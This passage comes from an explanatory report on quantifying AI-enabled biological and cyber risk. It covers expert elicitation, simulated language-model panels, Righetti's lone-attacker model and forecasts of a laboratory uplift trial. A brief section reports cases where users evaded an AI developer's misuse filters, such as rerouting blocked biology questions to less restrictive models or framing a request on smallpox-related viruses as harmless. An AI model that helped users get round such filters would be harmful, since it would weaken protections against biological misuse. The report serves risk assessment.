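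*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, points out that few specialists understand both AI development and the field where AI could be misused. A virologist may misjudge how fast models will improve, and an AI researcher may misjudge how hard virology is. If a study reports each group's forecasts separately, readers can at least see whether the groups disagree.

A conditional question needs a date for the condition as well as for the outcome. Attackers have two years to learn to use a model before 2028 begins if it first passes a test in early 2026, but almost no time if it first passes in late 2028. The question should also specify the policies that affect the risk, as Williams suggests. The 2022 tournament asked for overall estimates, so participants had to guess what governments would do. Two people who agreed about the technology could then give different estimates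 because only one of them expected DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

Researchers can also ask each person for a range, such as 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which are the values that the person thinks the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. The answers show each person's uncertainty as well as a central estimate. Ranges matter most for lopsided quantities. Someone who thinks there is a 90 percent chance of 2 attempted attacks and a 10 percent chance of 50 would give 2 as a best guess, but the expected number of successes depends on the average, which is 6.8.

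A range is harder to interpret when it is given for the probability of a single event. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent, their probability for the event is 1 percent, and a decision should be based on that figure. The range is still useful as a sign of how easily new evidence could change the forecast.

### One high answer

Suppose five forecasters estimate the annual risk of an epidemic, and the fifth then changes an answer of 1 percent to 20 percent:

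| Answers (% a year) | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 20 | 0.3 | 4.22 | 0.57 |

The mean rises tenfold, while the median, or middle answer, stays the same. The same thing happens in real surveys. The AI researchers whose mean answer was 16.2 percent had a median of 5 percent.

The median is safer if the fifth forecaster misread the question or typed 20 instead of 0.2, but it discards anything that person knows that the others do not. Someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 20 percent adds 4 percentage points to the estimate by itself. The geometric mean (here, the fifth root of the product of the five answers) is a compromise, although a single answer of zero makes it zero. The median alone is not enough for a decision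 about a possible disaster, so a study should publish the individual answers to let readers see what the median leaves out.

Researchers can also give some people's answers more weight. Cooke's classical model, an established approach, bases the weights on performance. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which used a panel of language models, gave the most weight to the panelists whose answers varied least between rounds. Consistency is a doubtful measure of reliability, because a panelist who ignores good arguments is also consistent.

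### The July 2025 study

The most detailed forecasts of how AI might affect biological risk come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025). The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity. Among the experts, 78 percent had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

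Participants then gave new forecasts under 13 assumptions about AI's abilities. One was that AI tested in the first quarter of 2026 would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants also considered cases in which AI had enabled 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to make live influenza virus, with and without measures to reduce the risk.

| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
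|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

An annual risk of 0.3 percent means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and 1.5 percent means about one every 67 years. Some of the other assumed abilities raised the forecast by a similar amount.

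The protective measures came in two sets. In the first, rules would require the leading AI models to be closed, and developers would protect them against jailbreaking. In the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. In the 50 percent scenario, AI had added 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the two sets together removed 0.85 points, or about nine-tenths of the increase. They also brought the forecast close to the baseline in the 10 percent scenario. But the leading open-weight models are now only months behind the closed ones, so the first set would require some developers to work very differently.

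The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts', but individual forecasters can disagree widely even when group medians are similar. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists answered nearly the same question, except that it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Their median was again 0.3 percent, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The error bars in the July study's charts show how uncertain the median is, not how widely individual answers varied. That uncertainty depends partly on how many people took part.

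Most participants in the July study did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched it by April 2025.

### Once a model meets the condition

Although the condition has been met, the current risk is not necessarily 1.5 percent a year. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after the o3 result was public, and the median was still 0.3 percent. Their participants were different, and some may not have known about o3. But the people who imagined AI matching top virologists may also have imagined it being far better than o3 at everything else. If so, their 1.5 percent was a forecast for conditions that don't exist yet, even though a model has passed the test.

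The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent is also not an estimate of what AI would cause. Someone who learns that AI has matched top virologists also learns that technology has advanced quickly, and may conclude that other dangerous tools have improved too. Suppose, as an invented example, that fast technological progress has a 20 percent probability. The risk of an epidemic is 1 percent if progress is fast and 0.1 percent if it is slow. AI passes the test with probability 0.9 in the fast case and 0.1 in the slow case, but passing has no effect on the risk. The probability of fast progress, given a pass, is

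(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69.

The conditional forecast is then about 0.72 percent if AI passes the test and 0.12 percent if it fails. The first figure is almost six times the second, even though the tested ability has no effect on the outcome.

The forecasts about safeguards have the same weakness, but their bias could go either way. Governments that require DNA screening might be unusually careful in other ways too, which would lower the risk even if screening had no effect. Or they might have required it because someone had just attempted an attack, which would suggest the risk was already higher.

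The July results hint that experts were reacting to a general impression of powerful AI. Their median forecast was 0.25 points higher when AI did well on a written test than when it had enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. This small gap could easily be chance, but it is surprising that the practical ability did not produce a clearly higher forecast, since a test score is worrying mainly because it suggests that AI could help people in practice.

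The median can rise fivefold even when most experts expect no change, so the two medians also don't show that a typical expert expected a fivefold increase. For example, three experts might give baselines of 0.1, 0.3 and 2 percent. When they assume that AI has passed the test, the first moves to 1.5 percent and the other two change nothing, so the median rises from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. To find the typical increase, a researcher has to divide each expert's second estimate by their baseline and then take the median of those ratios.

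All these numbers are also very small, and people are poor at judging very small probabilities, partly because they get almost no feedback. A decade without a large human-caused epidemic has a 97 percent chance if the annual risk is 0.3 percent and an 86 percent chance if it is 1.5 percent, so seeing one would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates. Answers to related questions are also hard to reconcile. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a probability of about 10 percent that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period. Yet the median expert forecast zero biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050. These forecasts can be consistent, since a pathogen could escape by accident or appear after 2050, but Williams suspects that some participants did not connect their overall estimates with their estimates for particular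 routes.

One defense of elicitation is that comparisons between probabilities can be sound even when the probabilities themselves are wrong. If all of a forecaster's probabilities are ten times too high, the ratios between them are still correct, and so is the ranking of safeguards. But the ratios are correct only if every probability is off by the same factor. A forecaster who adds one percentage point for anything alarming, whatever the baseline, will get them wrong.

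Better questions can make it easier to separate cause from correlation. The safeguard questions in the July study held AI's abilities fixed and changed only the policies, which is closer to asking what the policies would do. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the Active Site trial in 2026 found 25 percent of people succeeding with AI and 5 percent without it. This raised the median forecast for a large outbreak from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The median was 1.3 percent if half of the participants succeeded. Because the trial is randomized, its result depends less on unrelated conditions in the world than a benchmark score does. The forecasts suggest that a fivefold gain in the laboratory would only about double the risk, perhaps because an attacker faces other obstacles and because the question included accidents.

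Asking experts for forecasts can also show researchers what to measure next, even if an estimate such as the 1.5 percent figure is wrong. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that researchers tested o3 against virologists because experts had linked the ability being tested to a higher risk.

The alternatives also have problems. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, offer little reward for correcting a tiny probability years in advance, and they give traders a reason to keep their arguments secret. A developer who refuses to state a probability still has to decide how strict its safeguards should be, and so makes a similar judgment without writing it down. That is a good reason to collect forecasts, but a figure of 0.3 percent is still imprecise when half the forecasters gave answers outside a 200-fold range. It is better evidence that informed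 people take the risk seriously than of how large the risk is.

### Panels of language models

Because experts are scarce, slow and expensive, some researchers have begun using language models in their place. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* used both a human Delphi panel and a simulated one. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether simulated panels give reasonable answers.

They gave a language model five roles, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. In each role, the model read the evidence and gave an estimate with reasons. The model then acted as mediator and summarized the five answers without recommending a value. Finally, it revised its estimate in each role, and the panel's forecast was the mean of the five revised estimates. The process takes minutes and costs about a thousandth as much as a human study.

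Nobody knows the true probability that a criminal with AI will succeed at an attack, so Lorenz and Fritz had to validate the method indirectly. They first removed one score from the published results of AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, and had the panel estimate it from the other scores and descriptions of the agents. They did this for three benchmarks, with panels made from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. The correlation between the estimates and the real scores was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The estimates were also close to the real scores, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee.

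Next, Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, the correlation dropped to around zero. They take this as evidence that the panel was reasoning from the information and had not just memorized the published scores. But the drop fits both explanations, because a model that had memorized the scores would also fail without the names. The other two benchmarks provide stronger evidence against memorization, because their results appeared after the models' training data ended.

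The last test compared the panels with people. In an earlier study, two panels of cybersecurity experts had estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with the help of AI at five levels of ability, assuming the chance was 25 percent without AI. The two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 points from the higher panel's, and Lorenz and Fritz emphasize that this is closer than the human panels were to each other. But GPT-5.1 must then have been at least 11.6 points from the lower panel. Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from the higher panel and generally above it, which puts it nearly 30 points above the lower one if the order was the same at every level. The choice of model can therefore affect the estimate about as much as the choice of experts.

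Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecaster roles, and the results changed by only 2 or 3 points. They conclude that the procedure matters more than the knowledge attached to each role. The result also suggests that five roles played by one model are far from five independent opinions. If each estimate has a typical error of s, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the mean of k estimates is

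s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k).

Averaging five estimates cuts the typical error by 55 percent if their errors are independent, but by only 4 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. When errors are that correlated, close agreement within a panel is little reason for confidence.

The validation did not cover rare events. The estimates in the malware comparison ran from about 27 to 82 percent, and success in that range is little evidence that a panel can tell 0.3 percent from 1.5 percent. The validation also did not cover biology or the responses of real defenders, and Lorenz and Fritz say that other fields need their own tests. Better forecasting by language models would not fill these gaps either. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that models match superforecasters, casts doubt on results based on questions that had already resolved, because the answers can leak into the information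 a model receives. It recommends live tournaments instead, but many of the quantities in a risk estimate never resolve. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* had similar doubts about simulated experts, though many wanted them tested because human experts are scarce.

Simulated panels are already useful for work that no human panel could do. A researcher can ask a language model the same question 200 times, removing a different piece of evidence each time, but cannot ask 46 experts to do the same. The results show which evidence most affects the model's estimate, and so which assumptions the experts should spend their limited time on. Lorenz and Fritz suggest a similar division of labor within a single study, with people estimating the most important quantities and models estimating the minor ones.

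## Converting uplift into a probability of harm

Uplift measures how much AI helps people who are already attempting a task. To convert it into a probability of harm, forecasters multiply four factors: how many people could attempt an attack, what share of them try in a given year, how often an attempt succeeds, and how much damage a success causes. The first three give the expected number of successful attacks a year, and multiplying by the fourth gives the expected deaths or dollar losses.

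Uplift raises the probability of harm mainly by raising the success rate of attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people could attempt some attack, one in a million of them tries each year, and 2 percent of attempts succeed. The expected rate is then one success every 50 years. If AI raises the success rate to 6 percent, the expected rate rises to one every 17 years. AI would not change how many people have the money to try, and it might not change how deadly a successful attack is. But it could persuade more people to try, and if attempts also doubled, the expected rate would be one success about every eight years.

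### A model of the lone attacker

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organization GovAI, Righetti (2025) uses this method to estimate the annual chance that a person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, releases a virus and causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His chain has six factors.

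The first is the number of people who can afford the equipment. Righetti extrapolates from American data on degrees and wealth to estimate that this group includes about 150,000 people worldwide with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and 200 million others.

The second is the share who could make a virus about as complex as influenza in a working laboratory if they didn't have to evade the police. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that even a biologist with a doctorate could do it outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources. He settled on 20 percent for biologists with doctorates and 1 percent for science graduates.

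Those rates depend on how soon people give up. Righetti estimates from studies of past plots and a survey that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. At that rate, only 16 percent of those who put in a month would last six months. Yet the forecasts he used imply that 85 percent of science graduates' present chance of success comes from people who persist for at least six months. To add much risk, AI would therefore have to help people succeed within the few months that most of them would try. This makes the eight-week Active Site laboratory trial a more realistic test than it first appears.

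The third factor is the chance of overcoming everything a laboratory trial leaves out, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection. The fourth is willingness, the share of people who would put at least a month of effort into such an attack in a given year. The table shows these factors before and after a hypothetical advance in AI, and its last column is the product of the others.

| Group | People | Can make the virus | Overcome other obstacles | Willing, per million a year | Successful releases a year |
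|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.006 → 0.012 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.002 → 0.034 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.001 → 0.010 |

The total rises from about 0.008 to 0.057 releases a year. The fifth factor is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20 percent. Multiplying the total by this chance gives an annual risk of 0.16 percent before the advance and 1.1 percent after it. His own figures, 0.15 and about 1.0 percent, come from a simulation that draws each factor from a range.

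Before the advance, biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk, although they are less than a thousandth of the people counted. Afterward, science graduates account for 60 percent of the risk. The answer to the dispute over whether to study novices or trained people therefore depends on whether the aim is to estimate present risk or the risk that AI would add.

Righetti defines the advance by two test results. In a randomized controlled trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In another, it enables them to write attack plans that a panel chosen by the US national security community rates as satisfactory. But the trial result by itself raises the annual risk only to 0.47 percent. Righetti also assumes that the same AI would double the success rate of biologists with doctorates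 and multiply everyone else's by ten, which brings the risk to 0.69 percent. The rest of the increase comes from his assumption, which no uplift trial can test, that people without doctorates would become twice as willing to try once they knew that AI could help.

Help with planning, however, adds nothing to the total. Righetti leaves the third factor unchanged because he expects two effects to cancel out: AI improves people's plans, but the people it newly enables are less able on average than those who could already succeed.

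### Checking the number of deaths

The sixth factor is the number of deaths if an epidemic takes hold, which Righetti bases on natural epidemics. He reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he values the increase of 12,000 at about $100 billion. Dividing 14,000 by an annual risk of 1.0 percent gives 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, but his stated estimate is 2.5 million, which would make the increase about 22,000 deaths a year.

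The likely explanation is that the two totals are medians of his simulated results, while 2.5 million is close to the mean of his range for a single epidemic, 100,000 to 10 million. Expected deaths should be a mean, because rare, very large epidemics contribute much of the total. His 90 percent range for annual deaths after the advance is 1,200 to 305,000. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, their mean is about four times their median. Expected deaths would then rise from roughly 8,000 to 58,000 a year. This is only an approximation from the published ranges, but it suggests 12,000 is too low by Righetti's own assumptions.

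AI could also change the last two factors. In a second scenario, it helps people identify viruses more likely to cause an epidemic, so Righetti raises the chance that a release takes hold to 30 percent and the deaths per epidemic to 10 million. The annual risk rises only slightly, to 1.3 percent, but the median number of deaths almost quadruples to 52,000 a year.

### Changing the weakest inputs

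Because the model is only multiplication and addition, anyone can replace a doubtful number and see what happens. These results use the best guesses in the table above, with one assumption changed at a time:

| Assumption | Annual risk before the advance | Annual risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's best guesses | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| AI makes nobody more willing to try | 0.16% | 0.69% |
| Everyone is ten times less willing | 0.016% | 0.11% |
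| Everyone is ten times more willing | 1.6% | 11% |
| Biologists with doctorates are only as willing as science graduates are now | 0.05% | 0.92% |
| People without doctorates overcome the other obstacles half the time | 0.20% | 2.0% |
| Known viruses are unlikely to cause an epidemic | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| Known viruses are very likely to cause an epidemic | 0.29% | 2.0% |

Willingness matters most because it is so uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for willingness among science graduates runs from one-tenth to ten times his best guess, and the estimated risk changes in proportion.

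Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as willing as science graduates to attempt such an attack, partly because they know it is possible and are more likely to expect success. Without that assumption, AI would multiply the risk by 17 instead of 7, although the risk after the advance would be slightly lower.

The row on other obstacles reflects an inconsistency in Righetti's report. He argues that people who succeed in the laboratory are unusually capable, so he raises his estimate of their success elsewhere to 50 percent. But his tables use 26 percent in one place and 33 percent in another. Four tables also label the figure as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, although his totals work only if it is the share who succeed.

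The last two rows concern the 20 percent chance that a release causes an epidemic. Righetti gets this by multiplying a 40 percent chance that known viruses could cause one, a 50 percent chance that the attacker picks such a virus, and an 80 percent chance that it then spreads. The product is 16 percent, which he rounds up. Forecasters who answered a related question split into two camps, one near certainty and one near zero, so an average may describe a view that hardly anyone holds. The table therefore replaces the 40 percent with 10 and then 90.

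The model can also use the results of a real trial. In the Active Site researchers' combined analysis, the AI models of mid-2025 made success at a typical laboratory task an estimated 1.42 times as likely. If that ratio held for all three groups and nobody became more willing to try, the annual risk would rise from 0.16 to 0.23 percent. The interval around 1.42 included no effect, and newer models give better advice, so this calculation illustrates the method more than it estimates present risk.

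Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, a little below his. The similarity is weaker support for his estimate because they had read his draft and could have anchored on his numbers. Even so, some reviewers' 90 percent ranges for the same factor did not overlap. The medians are also hard to reconcile with each other. Among the six specialists, the median risk tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, but the median for annual deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

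### The same method for cyber attacks

A developer that has only a benchmark score needs a way to turn it into a success rate. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to do this for a single step of a cyber attack. In its scenario, a criminal group tricks its way into a large American company, installs malicious software, and steals data or demands a ransom. In a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that the group would succeed in creating and deploying the software.

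The researchers told the experts to assume that this chance was 25 percent without AI. They then showed the experts five hacking tasks from Cybench, ranked by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve each one, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest one their AI could reliably solve. The experts followed the IDEA protocol and had 15 minutes per task.

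| AI available to the criminals | Chance of success | Risk ratio | Percentage-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | n/a | n/a |
| Models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 | 30–35% | 1.2–1.4 | 5–10 |
| A model that saturates Cybench | 40–65% | 1.6–2.6 | 15–40 |

If the true figure for the strongest model is 50 percent, this step becomes twice as likely to succeed, and the expected number of successful attacks doubles if nothing else changes. But the evidence is thin. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what was being asked. The experts also had to judge how solving a puzzle relates to a criminal's work, which is what the study needed to establish. Models have improved so much since then that the bottom row is probably more relevant now.

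In December 2025, a team led by the research organization SaferAI extended the approach to whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps. First, researchers choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. Second, they split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage a successful attack causes. Third, they estimate these factors for attackers without AI help, using records of past incidents and an expert's review. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the team secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

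The fourth step is to match each factor with a benchmark. In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor at about five levels of AI capability. Each level is defined by the hardest task that the AI can solve more than 90% of the time. This lets researchers look up an estimate for any model whose score they know.

The last step uses a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the uncertainty in each factor. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for annual damage. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. All the values in a run come from the same expert so that the simulation does not combine one expert's view of attackers with another's incompatible view of defenses.

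*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. In seven of them, the AI models of the time increased the expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. AI seemed to increase the number of attackers and attempts and to improve each attempt, and these effects multiply. If AI raised each of the four factors by 30 percent, expected damage would almost triple (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9).

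Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the scenarios, and language models playing experts made the rest. Where the researchers could compare the two, people and models gave similar probabilities, but people generally expected more uplift in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Because expected damage is proportional to each of those quantities, relying on language models could change the total a lot. Many attacks begin by deceiving people, but the team had no suitable benchmark for that and used scores on hacking tasks instead.

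### How often anyone tries

For common crimes, a forecaster can start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. No lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, but that record puts only a loose limit on the risk. Fifty years without such an event would rule out only an annual risk above about 6 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

Righetti therefore looked for comparable events. He counted about two past cases in which a science graduate might plausibly have chosen an epidemic virus if one had been available, a rate of 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Plots to assassinate American presidents are about ten times as common. He chose a rate between the two. Forecasters in his survey gave rates of up to 100 per million. He found some of their answers unreasonably high and thought those forecasters might have misread the question.

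Official records may miss most attempts. For the poison ricin, public reports suggest about one incident in the United States every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. An error of that size would change his estimate of bioterrorism risk thirtyfold. Government agencies with secret records might be able to narrow the range.

The disagreement is also about motives. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and a simpler attack is more likely to get it. An infectious disease could also kill their own supporters. But a few ideologies favor mass death, and a person acting alone has fewer allies to protect. Both arguments could be right, since the second requires only a handful of people in the world. Past restraint is hard to interpret. People may have avoided epidemic weapons because they did not want them or because they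 expected to fail, and AI would weaken only the second reason.

Righetti's numbers imply a rate of attempts that investigators could look for. If people who would fail are as willing to try as those who would succeed, then between two and three people a year are already putting at least a month into such an attack, or about 80 over 30 years. There would be more than 300 attempts for every successful release, so evidence about attempts should arrive much sooner than evidence about epidemics.

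AI developers can now see some of this activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons work. In one, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to enhance the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. The request came through a service that hid its users' locations. The service later began sending biology questions to less restrictive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

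These cases show concealment but do not prove hostile intent. People in countries where Claude is unavailable have to hide their location even for harmless work, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. When it examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports sharply different readings of the cases. Andrew Weber, a former American defense official who reviewed them before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers." Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant to be weaponized.

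The cases are therefore weak evidence about the willingness factor in Righetti's model. The users were trained scientists with institutions behind them, while he modeled people acting alone. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so the absence of a lone attacker among them does not show that there were none. The cases are more direct evidence about access. Righetti's and SaferAI's scenarios both assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities. In Anthropic's influenza case, the filters limited a researcher to the company's weakest models, which Anthropic judged gave mainly clerical help. In another case, a customer of an illicit reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

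Attempts are easier to count in cybersecurity. Anthropic based one analysis on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. One person can open several accounts, so the number of attackers may be lower, but hundreds of cases a year are enough to show whether attempts are becoming more common.

### Linked factors and false precision

Multiplying factors also requires an assumption about how their errors are related. Suppose that each of six factors could be three times higher or lower than its best guess. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the product will be uncertain by a factor of about 15 in either direction (3^√6). If the errors all go the same way, that rises to a factor of 729 (3⁶). A simulation that treats linked errors as independent will give far too narrow a range.

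Some links also raise the central estimate. Skill that helps someone succeed in a laboratory also helps with later steps, and better odds of success attract more attackers. Righetti uses judgment to adjust for both. The SaferAI team acknowledges that it does not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, and that its method probably understates the risk when rare disasters cause most of the harm. Other links lower the risk, because governments and companies would strengthen their defenses after a successful attack.

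Critics worry that decision-makers will remember "1.0 percent" and forget that Righetti's 90 percent range runs from 0.15 to 13 percent. That range overlaps with his range for the risk without AI, which goes up to 1.4 percent. The same uncertain factors move both estimates together, so the overlap does not mean that AI might have no effect in his scenario. Similar models can also reach vastly different results, and Righetti points to two well-known analyses of nuclear terrorism, by Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, that did. The SaferAI team itself advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

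Modelers reply that someone who says AI "significantly" increases the risk is also guessing about attackers, success rates and damage, but without stating those guesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that a vague claim is hard to disprove, whereas a predicted tenfold rise in damage would look doubtful if annual losses stayed flat. Written estimates also let experts find exactly which factor they disagree on.

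This is a good defense of the method in cybersecurity, where attacks are frequent and companies record at least some of their losses. For biological attacks, nobody could check an annual risk of 1 percent within a useful time, but researchers can check the separate factors, especially laboratory success. If a trial found that AI added 3 percentage points instead of 10 for science graduates, and nothing else changed, the annual risk in Righetti's model would rise to 0.26 percent instead of 0.47 percent. The numbers are more useful for comparisons like this one, in which the doubtful assumptions stay fixed, than for estimating how likely an epidemic is.

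## Checking forecasts against results and revising them

Forecasts of benchmark scores and trial results can be checked within a year or two, unlike estimates of epidemic risk. In biology, AI matched expert virologists on a benchmark years earlier than people expected, but in a trial it helped novices in the laboratory less than they expected.

### Registering and scoring a forecast

To register a forecast, a forecaster deposits the question, the probability and the rule for deciding the answer, with a date stamp that nobody can alter, before they can learn the result. Active Site took similar precautions with its trial. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, it registered the trial before participants started work, and registered its detailed analysis plan later, but before its analysts knew who had used AI.

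The rule for scoring a forecast needs particular care, because changing it can make a wrong forecast count as right. After the laboratory work ended, the researchers cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, to allow for limits in their setup. They still did not know which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favor one group. The change can only have raised the success rates, so it doesn't explain why most forecasts were too high.

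Forecasts on yes-or-no questions are usually graded with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. For example, AI did not raise the success rate in the Active Site trial by at least 10 percentage points, so someone who had given that outcome a 70 percent chance would have scored 0.49 (0.7²), and someone who had given it a 20 percent chance would have scored 0.04 (0.2²).

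Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 20 percent and says so expects a score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Saying 0 percent to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.20, and hedging at 50 percent raises it to 0.25.

A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of skill, because an event correctly given a 20 percent chance still happens one time in five, and the forecast then gets a poor score of 0.64. Scorers therefore average over many questions. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites averages of 0.096 for superforecasters and about 0.121 for the general public on one standard set of questions. A gap that small would not show up reliably in a handful of questions. Averages from different sets are not comparable, since one set may be harder than another.

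The Brier score is nearly useless for very rare events. If the true annual risk of an epidemic is 0.3 percent, a forecaster who says 0.3 percent has an expected score of 0.0030, and one who says 1.5 percent has an expected score of 0.0031. This is a strong reason to ask forecasters about trials and benchmarks as well as epidemics.

Many of those questions have a number as the answer, so forecasters give percentiles instead of a single probability. Under a standard scoring rule, the penalty for a 95th percentile is 5 percent of the gap between the forecast and the result if the result is lower, and 95 percent of the gap if the result is higher. Suppose one person sets the 95th percentile for a success rate at 40 percent and another sets it at 15 percent. If the result is 5 percent, their penalties are 1.75 and 0.5 points, so the person with the narrower range has the lower penalty. If the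 result is 25 percent, their penalties are 0.75 and 9.5 points. Parry and colleagues used a scoring rule for percentiles on 12 questions about the Active Site trial.

### Too high on the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people for the Forecasting Research Institute. Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, the trial's last month, so respondents were forecasting a result that was nearly settled but unknown to them. The table gives the median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks. The last column is one median divided by the other, which is not quite the uplift a typical respondent expected.

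| Group | Forecasters | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% | n/a |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Everyone | 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | n/a | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The error about the control group could be bad luck, since a true success rate of 12 percent without AI would produce five or fewer successes in a group of 76 about one time in eleven. Luck cannot explain the error about AI users, because a true rate of 27 percent would produce four or fewer successes among 77 people about once in a million trials.

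Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, but the ranking depends on the measure. The virologists' medians imply that AI would raise success by a third, which is close to the trial's combined estimate of 1.32 and nearer to the observed ratio than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. The virologists' main mistake was to expect nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI. This is surprising, because virologists know firsthand how much tacit knowledge the work takes. Perhaps they have done these tasks for so long that they have forgotten how hard the first attempts were.

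The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Parry and colleagues compared virologists with everyone else, and superforecasters with both expert groups, on each of the two forecasts. None of the four differences was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The closest was the virologists' higher forecast for AI users, with a p-value of 0.065. These tests compare averages, which a few extreme answers can distort, while the published figures are medians. The researchers also drew repeated random samples from the answers, and the order from superforecasters to biosecurity experts to virologists held in more than 75 percent of them. They call this robust, but the order may have differed in almost a quarter of the samples.

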